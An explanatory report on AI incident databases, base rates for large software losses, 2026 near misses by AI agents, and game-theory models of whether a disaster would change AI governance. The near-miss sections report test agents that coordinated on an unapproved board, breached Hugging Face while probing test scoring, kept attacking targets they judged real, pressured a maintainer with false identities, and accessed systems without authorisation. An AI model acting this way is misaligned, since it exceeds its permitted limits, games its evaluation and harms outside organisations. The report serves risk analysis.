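Smaller catalogues cover only AI agents, and their counts differ. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had 30 incidents going back to 2022, according to *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026). Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, had found 59 by 30 October 2026, about twice as many, although its list covers a much shorter period, from July 2025 to September 2026 (IT Brew, *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had 44 cases in its *Documented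 AI Agent Incidents* by June 2026. It took 18 of these from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 examples of cheating and kept only the most interesting.

All of these counts depend on what journalists cover, what companies disclose and what editors have time to look for. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the AI Incident Database probably understates the number of incidents because it relies on media reports, and that the figures for past years keep changing. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. If journalists write twice as many articles about AI and the same share describe harm, the recorded number of incidents doubles even if the systems are no more dangerous. Journalists also shift their attention between subjects. The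 OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the reports into 14 themes and found that some were taking up a growing share of coverage while others declined or came and went.

Even a complete count of incidents would leave out much of what matters for timing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public data excludes sensitive details such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its browser history. Without those details, outsiders often can't tell whether an agent stopped because a safeguard worked or because it ran out of time.

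### A model of the incident count

A team at an AI forecasting hackathon fitted a statistical model to the AI Incident Database and published the results in January 2026. They projected that the yearly number of recorded incidents would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030.

The team used Poisson regression, which assumes that each year's count varies randomly around an expected number and that the expected number grows by a constant factor each year. They let the growth factor change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb steeply, gave recent years extra weight, and scaled up the latest year's count because it was incomplete. They used a separate model to divide the total among types of harm. They then ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions and calculated a 90% prediction interval, which should contain the true number nine times out of ten if future patterns resemble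 past ones.

To check the method, the team withheld the counts for 2022 to 2024 and predicted them from earlier years. The model did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when the count jumped. The team used the errors from these three years to set the width of the interval, which is little evidence for a forecast that runs to 2030. The interval also assumes that growth will not level off or change because of new laws. One person compiled half of the reports, so the interval could miss badly if that person stopped.

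A 6- to 11-fold rise over five years means growth of 43% to 62% a year. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and at that rate they would multiply 7.6 times in five years. The projection therefore mostly continues the recent trend, and it is a reasonable forecast of the database editors' workload.

The model counts every entry equally, whatever its severity, so its projection is not a forecast of a large disaster. Among the entries from May to July 2026, scammers in Florida used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to get money for a fake vet bill, and a name-reading system at an Arizona college skipped graduates at their ceremony. Another entry is a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. An elevenfold rise in scams like the one in Florida would not make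 a blackout more likely. Only 11 of the 148 entries fell under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, the group closest to what the forecasting panels worry about.

Small events can predict large ones when the same process produces both. Seismologists estimate how often large earthquakes will hit a region partly from how often small ones do, because the ratio between them is fairly stable. Nobody has shown a stable ratio between small and large AI incidents, and a small incident such as a fake picture has little in common with a large one such as a power grid failure.

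### Base rates for large losses

Estimates of how often rare, large events happen should usually count only the large ones. Statisticians often start by assuming that such events follow a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently and at a steady average rate. If something happened twice in the past ten years, its rate is 0.2 a year, so the expected number in the next five years is one. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2 × 5), or 63%. It is below 100% because some five-year periods would have two or more events and others none.

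Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.72 events a year, which implies an 11% to 97% chance of at least one event over five years.

AI has not yet caused a loss on the scale that most panels ask about, so any base rate has to come from other software and cyber failures. There were two clear cases in the ten years from 2015 to 2024. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that the American and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from Ukraine through multinational companies and did about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

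The 63% chance in the example comes from two losses of at least $5 billion in ten years. AI caused neither, so the calculation also requires a guess at the share of future losses this large that AI will cause. The table shows the chance of at least one AI-caused loss of $5 billion or more within five years, first with a steady rate for all losses of that size, whatever their cause, and then with a rate that starts at 0.2 a year and grows by half each year.

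| AI's share of large software and cyber losses | Steady rate | Rate rising by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 23% |
| 25% | 22% | 48% |
| 50% | 39% | 73% |
| 100% | 63% | 93% |

The 50% growth rate is only an illustration, taken from the growth in recorded incidents, and large losses may well grow much more slowly. Someone who expects AI to write most software and carry out most cyberattacks would choose a row near the bottom, while someone who expects AI to remain one tool among many would choose the top row. Past losses can't settle which row is right, because ten years without an AI-caused loss of $5 billion are compatible, by the same 95% standard, with any rate up to about 0.3 a year. A rate of 0.3 would mean a 78% chance of at least one such loss in the next five years.

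The answer also depends on the size of loss in question, because losses of this kind are heavy-tailed: the largest may be several times the size of the second largest, and one event can outweigh all the others combined. The largest cryptocurrency theft on record was $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, until thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The new record was more than four times the old one, so a plan for a theft slightly larger than the worst so far would have badly underestimated the loss.

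The expert panel's $100 billion threshold is 20 times $5 billion. If a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, losses of $100 billion occur at a rate of 0.01 a year, a 5% chance in five years. If a loss ten times as large is only about three times as rare, the five-year chance is 20%. Both percentages cover software and cyber losses from every cause, so the chances for AI-caused losses alone would be lower, and two events are far too few to show which ratio is right. The panel's implied 15% by 2031, which also covers events that kill 50 people, is compatible with this arithmetic, but the arithmetic is too uncertain to favor it over almost any other figure.

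### Near misses during tests in 2026

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which uses a language model to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database, finds that only 2% of them happened before a system's release. The most alarming events of 2026 mostly happened before release, while companies or governments were testing what their agents could do.

The breach of Hugging Face in July is the largest. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that it believed it had isolated. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR, which investigated afterwards, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* describes the result as a compromise of Hugging Face's production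 infrastructure, meaning the live systems it runs for users. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published detailed reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests that went back to April, so the delay was up to about three months. It had run these tests with Irregular, a security company, and had meant the models to attack fictional targets:

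- Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company whose web address matched that of a fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of live data. Across four runs, it kept attacking after concluding that the target was probably real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library that programmers around the world use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's network.
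- An unreleased research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 addresses on the internet instead, and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the system was real.

These three cases are hard to combine into one lesson. One model stopped when it had evidence that it was attacking a real company, but another continued despite similar evidence. In all three, a mistake in the test setup exposed real organisations to the model, and better isolation would have prevented the harm whatever the model did.

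The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time), had a similar incident in July. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its volunteer maintainer, who refused. Investigators found no resulting harm, and the institute reported the episode on 4 August, at most five weeks later. The 8% rate does not apply to products on sale, because the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to see the most they could do.

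In another case, an OpenAI agent working on a research task gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, whereas the agents in the other breaches were following instructions to attack something, even if they attacked the wrong thing.

The AI Incident Database also lists a test in which Google's Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies, and an incident in which an OpenAI research agent compromised a chip-design server inside OpenAI. Mawson adds that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms.

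More incidents have probably happened than are public. In Manifold Security's list, the median time between an agent's first harmful action and the disclosure was 70 days. If that delay holds, more than half of the agent incidents from November 2026 will become public only in 2027, and the list can't include those that companies never disclose. Fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% named the exact model and version.

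### Attacks with AI agents in late 2026

Criminals and states have used agents too, and some of their attacks have come much closer to a shock financially. In November 2025, Anthropic described an early case in which a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 targets and automated 80% to 90% of the work. By autumn 2026, such reports had become common. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in which an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a weakness and reached personal data in a single sequence. Attackers also reportedly used agents to take medical records in Argentina and emergency dispatch records in Taipei.

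The only source for the fastest attack reported so far is David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency. He told CNN that more than 30 types of AI agents had broken into a customer's systems, stolen data and encrypted every file within 14 minutes. The company took about four and a half hours to notice. According to Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data*, nobody has independently verified this, and the company remains unnamed. If it is accurate, people have far less time to intervene than in most earlier attacks of this kind.

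The theft from Binance was much larger. The attackers began preparing in June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool downloaded software they had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they posed as recruiters and tricked a second employee into opening a malicious "assignment". On 20 October they used the second employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices, and nine days later they began the theft, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea, whose leader's sister called the claim a "grave political provocation". By 3 November Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion.

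It is doubtful that this was an AI disaster. The attackers had worked for months and had already deceived two employees, so they might well have found another way to the computers of those employees' colleagues. The theft may therefore fail Manifold's test that the loss would not have happened without the AI. There is also no sign that Binance's tool behaved unexpectedly, as the Metaculus questions require. The theft was several times larger than Manifold's $1 billion threshold, but the public argument was about North Korea.

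The case is also hard to classify in a count of large losses. If it qualifies, there were three software and cyber losses of $5 billion or more in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, and the chance of another within five years rises from 63% to 78%. If only the money that Binance failed to freeze counts, the loss is about $3.5 billion, which is below the threshold, and the chance stays at 63%. Attributing only part of the theft to AI, say a tenth, would add another guess.

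### Whether near misses predict disasters

People who see the near misses as a warning argue that a disaster requires several things to go wrong in sequence, and that most of them have now happened at least once. Agents have escaped from isolation, cooperated in the hundreds, attacked outsiders and carried on when the target was evidently real. Globaia's *Real-world incident record* quotes the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that the Hugging Face breach felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The agents in that case made little effort to hide, and she doubted there would be another warning as clear before it was too late.

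A smaller incident of the same kind also preceded the July attack. In May 2026, agents apparently linked to OpenAI made thousands of edits to a German programming wiki and used it to coordinate with one another, according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki*. Two months later, a much larger group of agents coordinated on an unapproved board and attacked a company. But the database's editors added the wiki case only after July, so nobody relying on their records could have used it as a warning.

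The opposing reading is that the near misses show containment working. Developers run these tests to find out what agents will do before customers get them, often with safeguards off, so some bad behaviour is expected. In the British tests, a volunteer rejected the malicious code. One of Anthropic's models stopped by itself. METR found that none of the agents in its 44 cases had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. Each failure also gives engineers something to fix. The AI Incident Database follows the example of aviation, where investigators and engineers have cut deaths per passenger mile 81-fold since 1970.

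This reading fits some of the cases much better than others. In the Hugging Face case, containment failed, and Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. The three breaches Anthropic disclosed were real intrusions, and some went unreported for months. METR's finding predates the July breach and shows only that monitoring could have caught the agents "if applied", not that developers had applied it. METR also says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report. The volunteer's refusal prevented harm, but he wasn't one of the institute's safeguards.

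Near misses also cover only some of the risks. The 2026 cases provide evidence about cyberattacks but almost none about infrastructure errors, such as an AI controller misjudging the load on a power grid, because no comparable infrastructure near miss is on record.

Estimating the chance of a disaster from near misses requires knowing how often such incidents become disasters. AI companies' own agents are known to have breached eight outside systems in 2026, if the three that Gemini reached count separately. Suppose they breach ten a year from now on. If each breach has a 1% chance of becoming a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in five years is about 40%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is about 5%. There have been too few incidents to tell which rate is closer to the truth, since even fifty breaches without a disaster would be unsurprising at either rate. It would help to know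 how many times agents ran without incident, but few of the major cases of 2026 have a published total of runs. The British institute's case, with 122 runs, is an exception.

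## Arguments and models on whether a shock would change behaviour

People who expect a survivable shock to help governance usually think it would do so in four steps. It would change what people believe about AI, make the danger common knowledge among rivals, make it politically easier to act, and open a policy window for proposals already drafted. Critics dispute each step. Researchers have also used game theory to study whether rivals who became more afraid of a disaster would slow down, and have reached opposite conclusions.

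### From a shock to a law

People often know about a danger and do nothing until an event makes it feel real. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* illustrates this with a personal story. The writer knew that a habit was unhealthy but felt fine and carried on. Then a routine blood test at work showed high triglycerides, a type of fat, and the writer changed the habit almost immediately.

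Unlike a blood test, an AI incident has no agreed scale for interpreting it. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people must judge for themselves whether an incident is a "warning shot", so anyone who promises to worry once they see one is only promising to worry once they are convinced. An AI's first attempts at deception or threats will probably look clumsy. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened its users in 2023, many people found it funny because it had no way to carry out the threats.

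Even a serious finding may not change a sceptic's mind by much. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The question that mattered most to their disagreement was whether evaluators would find an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a discovery would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of doom from 0.1% to 1%. According to the post, 1% would probably not be enough to make researchers raise the alarm together. But it is a tenfold increase, and governments spend money on less likely dangers, such as asteroid strikes.

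How much an event changes someone's mind also depends on what they already believed. Within months of first seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, Holly Elmore gave up a career in another field and founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development. Millions of other people saw the same program and did not change careers. Elmore explains in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025) that she already had detailed views about how hard it would be for a machine to learn language, and about what would follow if one did.

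The second step concerns rivals. A company that privately fears its own technology has little reason to slow down if it thinks its competitors are unworried. A public disaster becomes common knowledge: every company knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on. But they may still draw different conclusions. A Chinese official could take an American AI disaster as proof of American carelessness, and an American official could see a Chinese disaster the same way. Nor can anyone infer from a rival's fear that it has slowed down.

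The third step is that a shock makes action easier to defend, because voters have seen the failure. Some industry opposition might also weaken. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that much stronger action might become justified with better evidence of concrete danger and enough detail to write rules that work. But a shock also makes other policies easier to defend, including military retaliation and a crash programme to build better AI. A very large disaster could leave officials too busy with the emergency to write rules for AI.

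Finally, someone has to have a proposal ready, and it may have little to do with the cause of the disaster. The usual example is the American invasion of Iraq after the September 2001 attacks. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a loose connection could also favour caution, because politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could use a small disaster caused by a much weaker system to get the ban passed. In that case the first step hardly matters, because those politicians had made up their minds before the disaster.

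### Tan's model, in which fear does not slow the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a warning shot would leave the main incentive to race untouched. David Tan, who works on finance, released the model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays an investment cost, *I*. With probability *π* the AI turns out safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the follower receives a share, *S*. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe that costs each side *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

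- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

Both payoffs include the same catastrophe term, (1 − *π*)*D*, because the follower suffers as much as the leader. When a state compares the two roles by subtracting one payoff from the other, that term cancels, leaving (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The table shows what happens when the loss from the catastrophe rises tenfold.

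| | Catastrophe costs 500 | Catastrophe costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff from moving first | 30 | −420 |
| Expected payoff from moving second | −50 | −500 |
| Advantage of moving first | 80 | 80 |

If the catastrophe's harm is set at 5,000, the leader expects to lose 420 by deploying, but it deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 500 if its rival deployed first. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which states deploy despite an expected loss. With these numbers, the region starts at a prize of about 11, above which a state prefers leading to following. It ends where deploying no longer brings an expected loss, which is at a prize of 67 if the harm is 500 and 567 if it is 5,000. A more harmful catastrophe therefore widens the region.

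Nuclear deterrence differs from Tan's model, in which a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against striking, and the more harm a war would do, the more cautious the state becomes.

Tan assumes that the racers would learn from a warning shot that a catastrophe is worse than they thought. But they could also learn that it is more likely, which does change the result. If both states cut their estimate of the chance that the AI is safe from 90% to 50%, the advantage of moving first falls from 80 to 40. At 10% the advantage disappears, because neither state expects to win enough to cover its investment. The estimate has to fall that far only because the prize is so large relative to the investment, and many people in the industry also see it that way.

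A shock can even speed up the race if each state trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. Letting the rival go first then means accepting a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 10%. If the catastrophe counts as a loss of 500, the advantage of moving first is 130, and if it counts as a loss of 5,000, the advantage is 580. Tan calls this extra incentive to move first a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the feared disaster. The people most alarmed by a shock could therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Both states can reason this way at once, although they can't both be right about whose AI is safer.

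Tan proposes making the leader's payoff differ from the follower's, for example through a penalty that only the leader pays if its AI proves unsafe. In the example with equally safe states, a penalty of more than 800 would make waiting the better choice, even if the catastrophe itself cost 5,000. Tan calculates that the penalty should be twice what the catastrophe costs each state if deployment is to serve their joint interests, since the leader would otherwise ignore its rival's loss. He concedes that nobody could put up that much money against global ruin, but a smaller penalty still helps. In practice, he would have the leader deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. The leader would have to forfeit the money before any catastrophe, because afterwards there might be nobody left to collect it.

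The other way is to share the prize. If the follower received 45% of it, moving first would become a slight disadvantage, because only the leader pays for the investment. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a treaty that redistributes the profits of AGI. He thinks a state might accept even a large penalty in exchange for total dominance, so he recommends using both methods together. In his view, a warning shot would matter if it was severe enough to bring about such measures.

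The cancellation also depends on the catastrophe hurting a state equally whoever causes it, which is a reasonable assumption for human extinction but a poor one for most survivable shocks. If an American AI system blacked out Chicago, the damage would fall mainly on the United States, and the developer could face lawsuits that its competitors would not. Like Tan's penalty, fear of a repeat would then give the developer a reason to be careful. So a shock could make companies more careful about blackouts without slowing the race towards the systems that Tan worries about.

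### A model in which mutual restraint can hold

The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by giving less attention to risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both incur a shared loss, *c*, which covers dangers such as loss of control, new weapons and war between great powers. If both make the same choice, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*.

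Suppose being first is worth 100, being second 20, and a restrained country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. The table gives a country's expected payoff for shared costs of 10 and 100.

| The country's choice | Rival restrained | Rival accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint, shared cost 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Acceleration, shared cost 10 | 74 | 50 |
| Restraint, shared cost 100 | 60 | −64 |
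| Acceleration, shared cost 100 | −16 | −40 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and receive 50, although they would have received 60 if both had held back. When the cost is 100, a country does best by holding back if it expects its rival to do the same, so an agreement to hold back could last.

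In general, mutual restraint is stable if *c* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The right-hand side is the part of the first-mover advantage that a country can expect to gain by accelerating against a restrained rival, which is 24 in this example. A shock that raised both countries' estimate of the shared cost from 10 to 100 would therefore make mutual restraint stable. It would not guarantee restraint, because mutual acceleration would also remain stable. A country that expects its rival to accelerate gains 24 by accelerating too, whatever the shared cost is.

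Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries invest over many rounds and earn money from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if careful development earns more than reckless development. In the example, if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each round, restraint could be stable even with a shared cost of only 10, as long as a country earned at least 3.5 more per round by being careful. A minor accident might help create that difference by driving customers away from reckless developers. Abraham and colleagues note a similar possibility as a limit of their model, that small accidents could cause a public backlash, stall progress and reduce the first-mover advantage. In that case, a shock could change behaviour without persuading anyone that AI might kill everybody.

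### Why the models disagree

The two models differ on what happens if a state waits. Tan assumes the race is already under way, so a rival will deploy if the state does not. The RAND model starts earlier, when both countries can still choose restraint. But once a country expects its rival to accelerate, the shared harm cancels out in the RAND model, as it does in Tan's.

Tan's example comes out differently if it includes a third outcome, in which neither state deploys and both receive zero. A state that trusted its rival to wait would then compare deploying with zero. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 500, the state's expected payoff from deploying would be 30, so it would deploy. If the loss were 5,000, the expected payoff would be -420, so it would wait. The tenfold increase in the loss, which made no difference in the original example, would therefore be enough to stop the race.

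*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely doom must be before such a pause is stable. If *W* is how good winning would be and *D* is how bad doom would be, the threshold is *W* / (*W* + *D*). Someone who considers doom nine times as bad as winning is good should prefer a mutual pause once the probability of doom exceeds 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The sceptics in Tetlock's study would have moved to that level, so on these assumptions even a small change of mind could be just enough to make a treaty attractive.

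Other models also leave room for cooperation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate if it could rely on the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation. That most of the models allow cooperation doesn't make Tan wrong, because mutual restraint can be stable in a model only if the players have that option. Whether real governments have it depends on what they can verify.

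A shock that convinced the United States and China that AI was more dangerous would therefore not be enough if neither could check what the other was doing. Each would still have reason to expect the worst, as in Tan's model. If the shock led them to accept inspections or monitoring of computer chips, they would be closer to the game in which restraint can last. But Tan argues that even good monitoring might lead a state that saw its rival about to deploy to rush out its own unfinished system to avoid losing. This is another reason he wants states to share the prize.

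### Eight conditions for a useful shock

The models give little indication of which events would frighten people. The 2026 LessWrong essay that compared the attacks on Ukraine's power grid and Colonial Pipeline offers a checklist of eight conditions for this. It counts a warning shot as successful only if effective action against superintelligence follows.

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible given what is known today |
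| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent something worse |
| Visceral | People notice it and it makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | The effects arrive quickly enough for society to experience a single moment |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to make them re-examine their beliefs |
| Attributed to AI | People think AI caused it, whether or not they are right |
| Backlash | People become hostile to further AI development |
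| Response available | Well-placed advocates have a credible policy ready |

The essay applies the first seven conditions to several kinds of event. It leaves out the eighth, the supply of ready policies, because that depends mostly on advocates' work beforehand and little on the type of disaster.

An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It is also plausible, since recent AI systems have increased the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen, and nobody can reliably put safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter. It is less certain to be timely, because a severe pandemic could absorb governments' attention for years while AI companies carried on almost as before.

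The greater difficulty is proving that AI was involved. Scientists still don't know where the 1918 influenza pandemic began, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. An AI company could search its records for the conversations that helped the attacker, but it may have kept only those its filters flagged as dangerous, and the filters may have missed the ones that helped. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts and models, or use a downloaded model that leaves no records with any company.

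Even if investigators proved that AI had contributed to a pandemic, the pandemic might make AI more popular. Researchers would probably use AI to develop vaccines and treatments, and governments would want more of it to monitor orders of synthetic DNA. Better preparation for pandemics would save lives, but it would not reduce other dangers from advanced AI.

A cyberattack on infrastructure would be easier to connect to AI. In the breach of nine Mexican government agencies, for example, how fast the attackers changed their code was a clear sign that they were using AI. AI providers can also sometimes detect such operations, as Anthropic did in 2025. An attack is likely, because power, water, food, transport and money depend on many computer systems, and attackers disrupted some of them before capable AI agents existed. But defenders may find and fix weaknesses first if they get early access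 to the best models. The most damaging attacks seem more likely to have a political or military motive than to be for ransom, since the Colonial Pipeline attackers received $4.4 million but attracted the attention of the White House.

By the essay's definition, an attack on infrastructure disrupts a service that people rely on, so people would notice it, but it might not surprise them. Experts have warned of such attacks for years, films have depicted them, and the public may get used to them as they become more frequent. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and investigators have not confirmed whether AI played a part. An attack would change many minds only if it were unusually severe or if AI's role in it were unexpectedly large.

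People might also blame the attacker rather than the software, especially during a wider conflict. AI companies would point out that the skills an AI uses to break into systems also help defend them, as Anthropic did in explaining why it kept developing Claude after the 2025 attacks. That argument would become less convincing if the promised defences failed to stop further attacks.

The checklist is useful for finding weak points, but it is too strict as a test of whether a shock would improve governance. Its condition on backlash assumes that the right response is to restrain AI development, but a public that still likes AI could support mandatory incident reports or stronger liability. A shock also needn't meet every condition fully. An unsurprising attack could still give a government an excuse to pass a law it already wanted. Some of the conditions also conflict, since a larger disaster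 makes a stronger impression but may leave governments less able to act.

### Wrong causes and the case for building faster

Elmore describes how people could learn nothing about AI from a disaster. She imagines an AI that controls machines in intensive care units and decides that costs and suffering would be lower if the patients were dead. Several thousand people die, but the news comes from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a bad software update. A victim's family suspects murder. When investigators eventually identify the AI as the cause, many people have already settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some who accept the findings argue about whether such patients should be on life support at all.

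The story is invented, and real investigators might do better. Thousands of deaths in hospitals that used the same system would leave a pattern, and the manufacturer would face enormous lawsuits. But the story is realistic about the first few days, when journalists need an explanation before anyone has a reliable one. Conversely, the public might blame AI for a blackout caused by an ordinary software fault, and legislators might then regulate AI heavily and do nothing about the faulty software.

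Knowing that AI caused a shock doesn't settle how to respond. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that after an AI-assisted biological attack, AI companies could argue for more intelligent models on the grounds that a smarter one would have seen through the attacker's tricks. The argument could be sincere, since a more capable model might really be better at refusing such requests. But it might also be more dangerous in other ways, so Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a sensible-looking fix could make the larger problem worse.

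Military shocks would create even stronger pressure to speed up. A government that lost a battle to AI-controlled drones would want better drones, and its voters might agree. Ukraine's General Staff credits robotic platforms with reducing casualties by up to 30%, according to the LessWrong essay, and a public that hears this has reason to want machines at the front instead of soldiers. Governments could still limit the most capable general models while paying for AI that screens DNA orders or repairs software, but it is harder to say whether they would make that distinction in an emergency.

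AI companies might also fail to learn the right lesson because they don't understand their systems well enough. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the engineers could learn from the fire because they understood every part of the spacecraft and had nearly made it work. AI companies train their systems without designing each internal part, and when a model misbehaves they usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. After an accident they can still improve passwords, network isolation and emergency procedures, but they may be unable to find out why the model tried to do something harmful.

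### Concern without a disaster

Some people who want tighter control of AI think it doesn't require a disaster. Public concern is already widespread in the United States. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity. Concern might grow if AI took many people's jobs, or if, as *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, a technical advance produced systems that acted on their own initiative in unsettling ways.

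Political leaders also have a personal reason to take extinction seriously, because they would die too. Most disasters that led to new laws did not threaten legislators' lives. People who make this argument compare AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had exploded one. But recognising a danger early does not ensure restraint if a rival might exploit the same technology. When American leaders understood what an atomic bomb could do, they built one as fast as they could, partly because they feared that Germany would build one first.

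Opinion polls are also a poor measure of priorities. People can agree that AI is moving too fast and still vote on the cost of housing. A shock might therefore change how much people care about AI more than what they think of it. If so, its effect would depend on how concerned the public already was. Even a modest shock might be enough to get a law passed in a country where most people wanted tighter rules but few made them a priority. The same event could be dismissed as a strange accident if people had barely thought about AI before.

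People who are unsure how governments would respond to a disaster often think preparation is worthwhile, because it matters most when the response could go either way. If a disaster were certain to produce good laws, or certain to produce bad ones, preparing would make little difference. Suppose there is a 31% chance of a qualifying disaster by 2035, as the medians of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel imply, and that preparation raises the chance of a good response from 30% to 40%. The chance that a disaster occurs by then and leads to a good response would rise by about three percentage points. The gain is modest, but drafting laws and explaining the danger to officials is cheap, and the work would still be useful if something other than a disaster prompted political interest.

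Elmore thinks campaigners should spend their time persuading people now, because only those who already understand the danger will recognise an incident as a warning. One commenter mostly agreed but said campaigners might choose some activities differently if they expected progress to come in short bursts. A group that has spent years preparing for a particular kind of incident may also be too ready to see it in ambiguous evidence, and a few false alarms could make officials less willing to listen when a serious incident occurred.

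### The objection to hoping for a disaster

Elmore has often heard people on her side say that they just have to hope for warning shots. She finds this callous because AI safety work is meant to prevent AI from killing people, so someone who welcomes a smaller disaster is hoping for the work to fail. She adds that the deaths might achieve nothing, because the public could easily misunderstand them.

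Someone who hopes for a survivable shock could argue that a thousand deaths are better than human extinction. That comparison is hard to dispute, but accepting the deaths would not guarantee avoiding extinction. A disaster that killed a thousand people might prevent a larger one, have no effect, or speed up the race in the way Tan describes. The people who died would also have had no say in whether their lives were worth risking for a better law.

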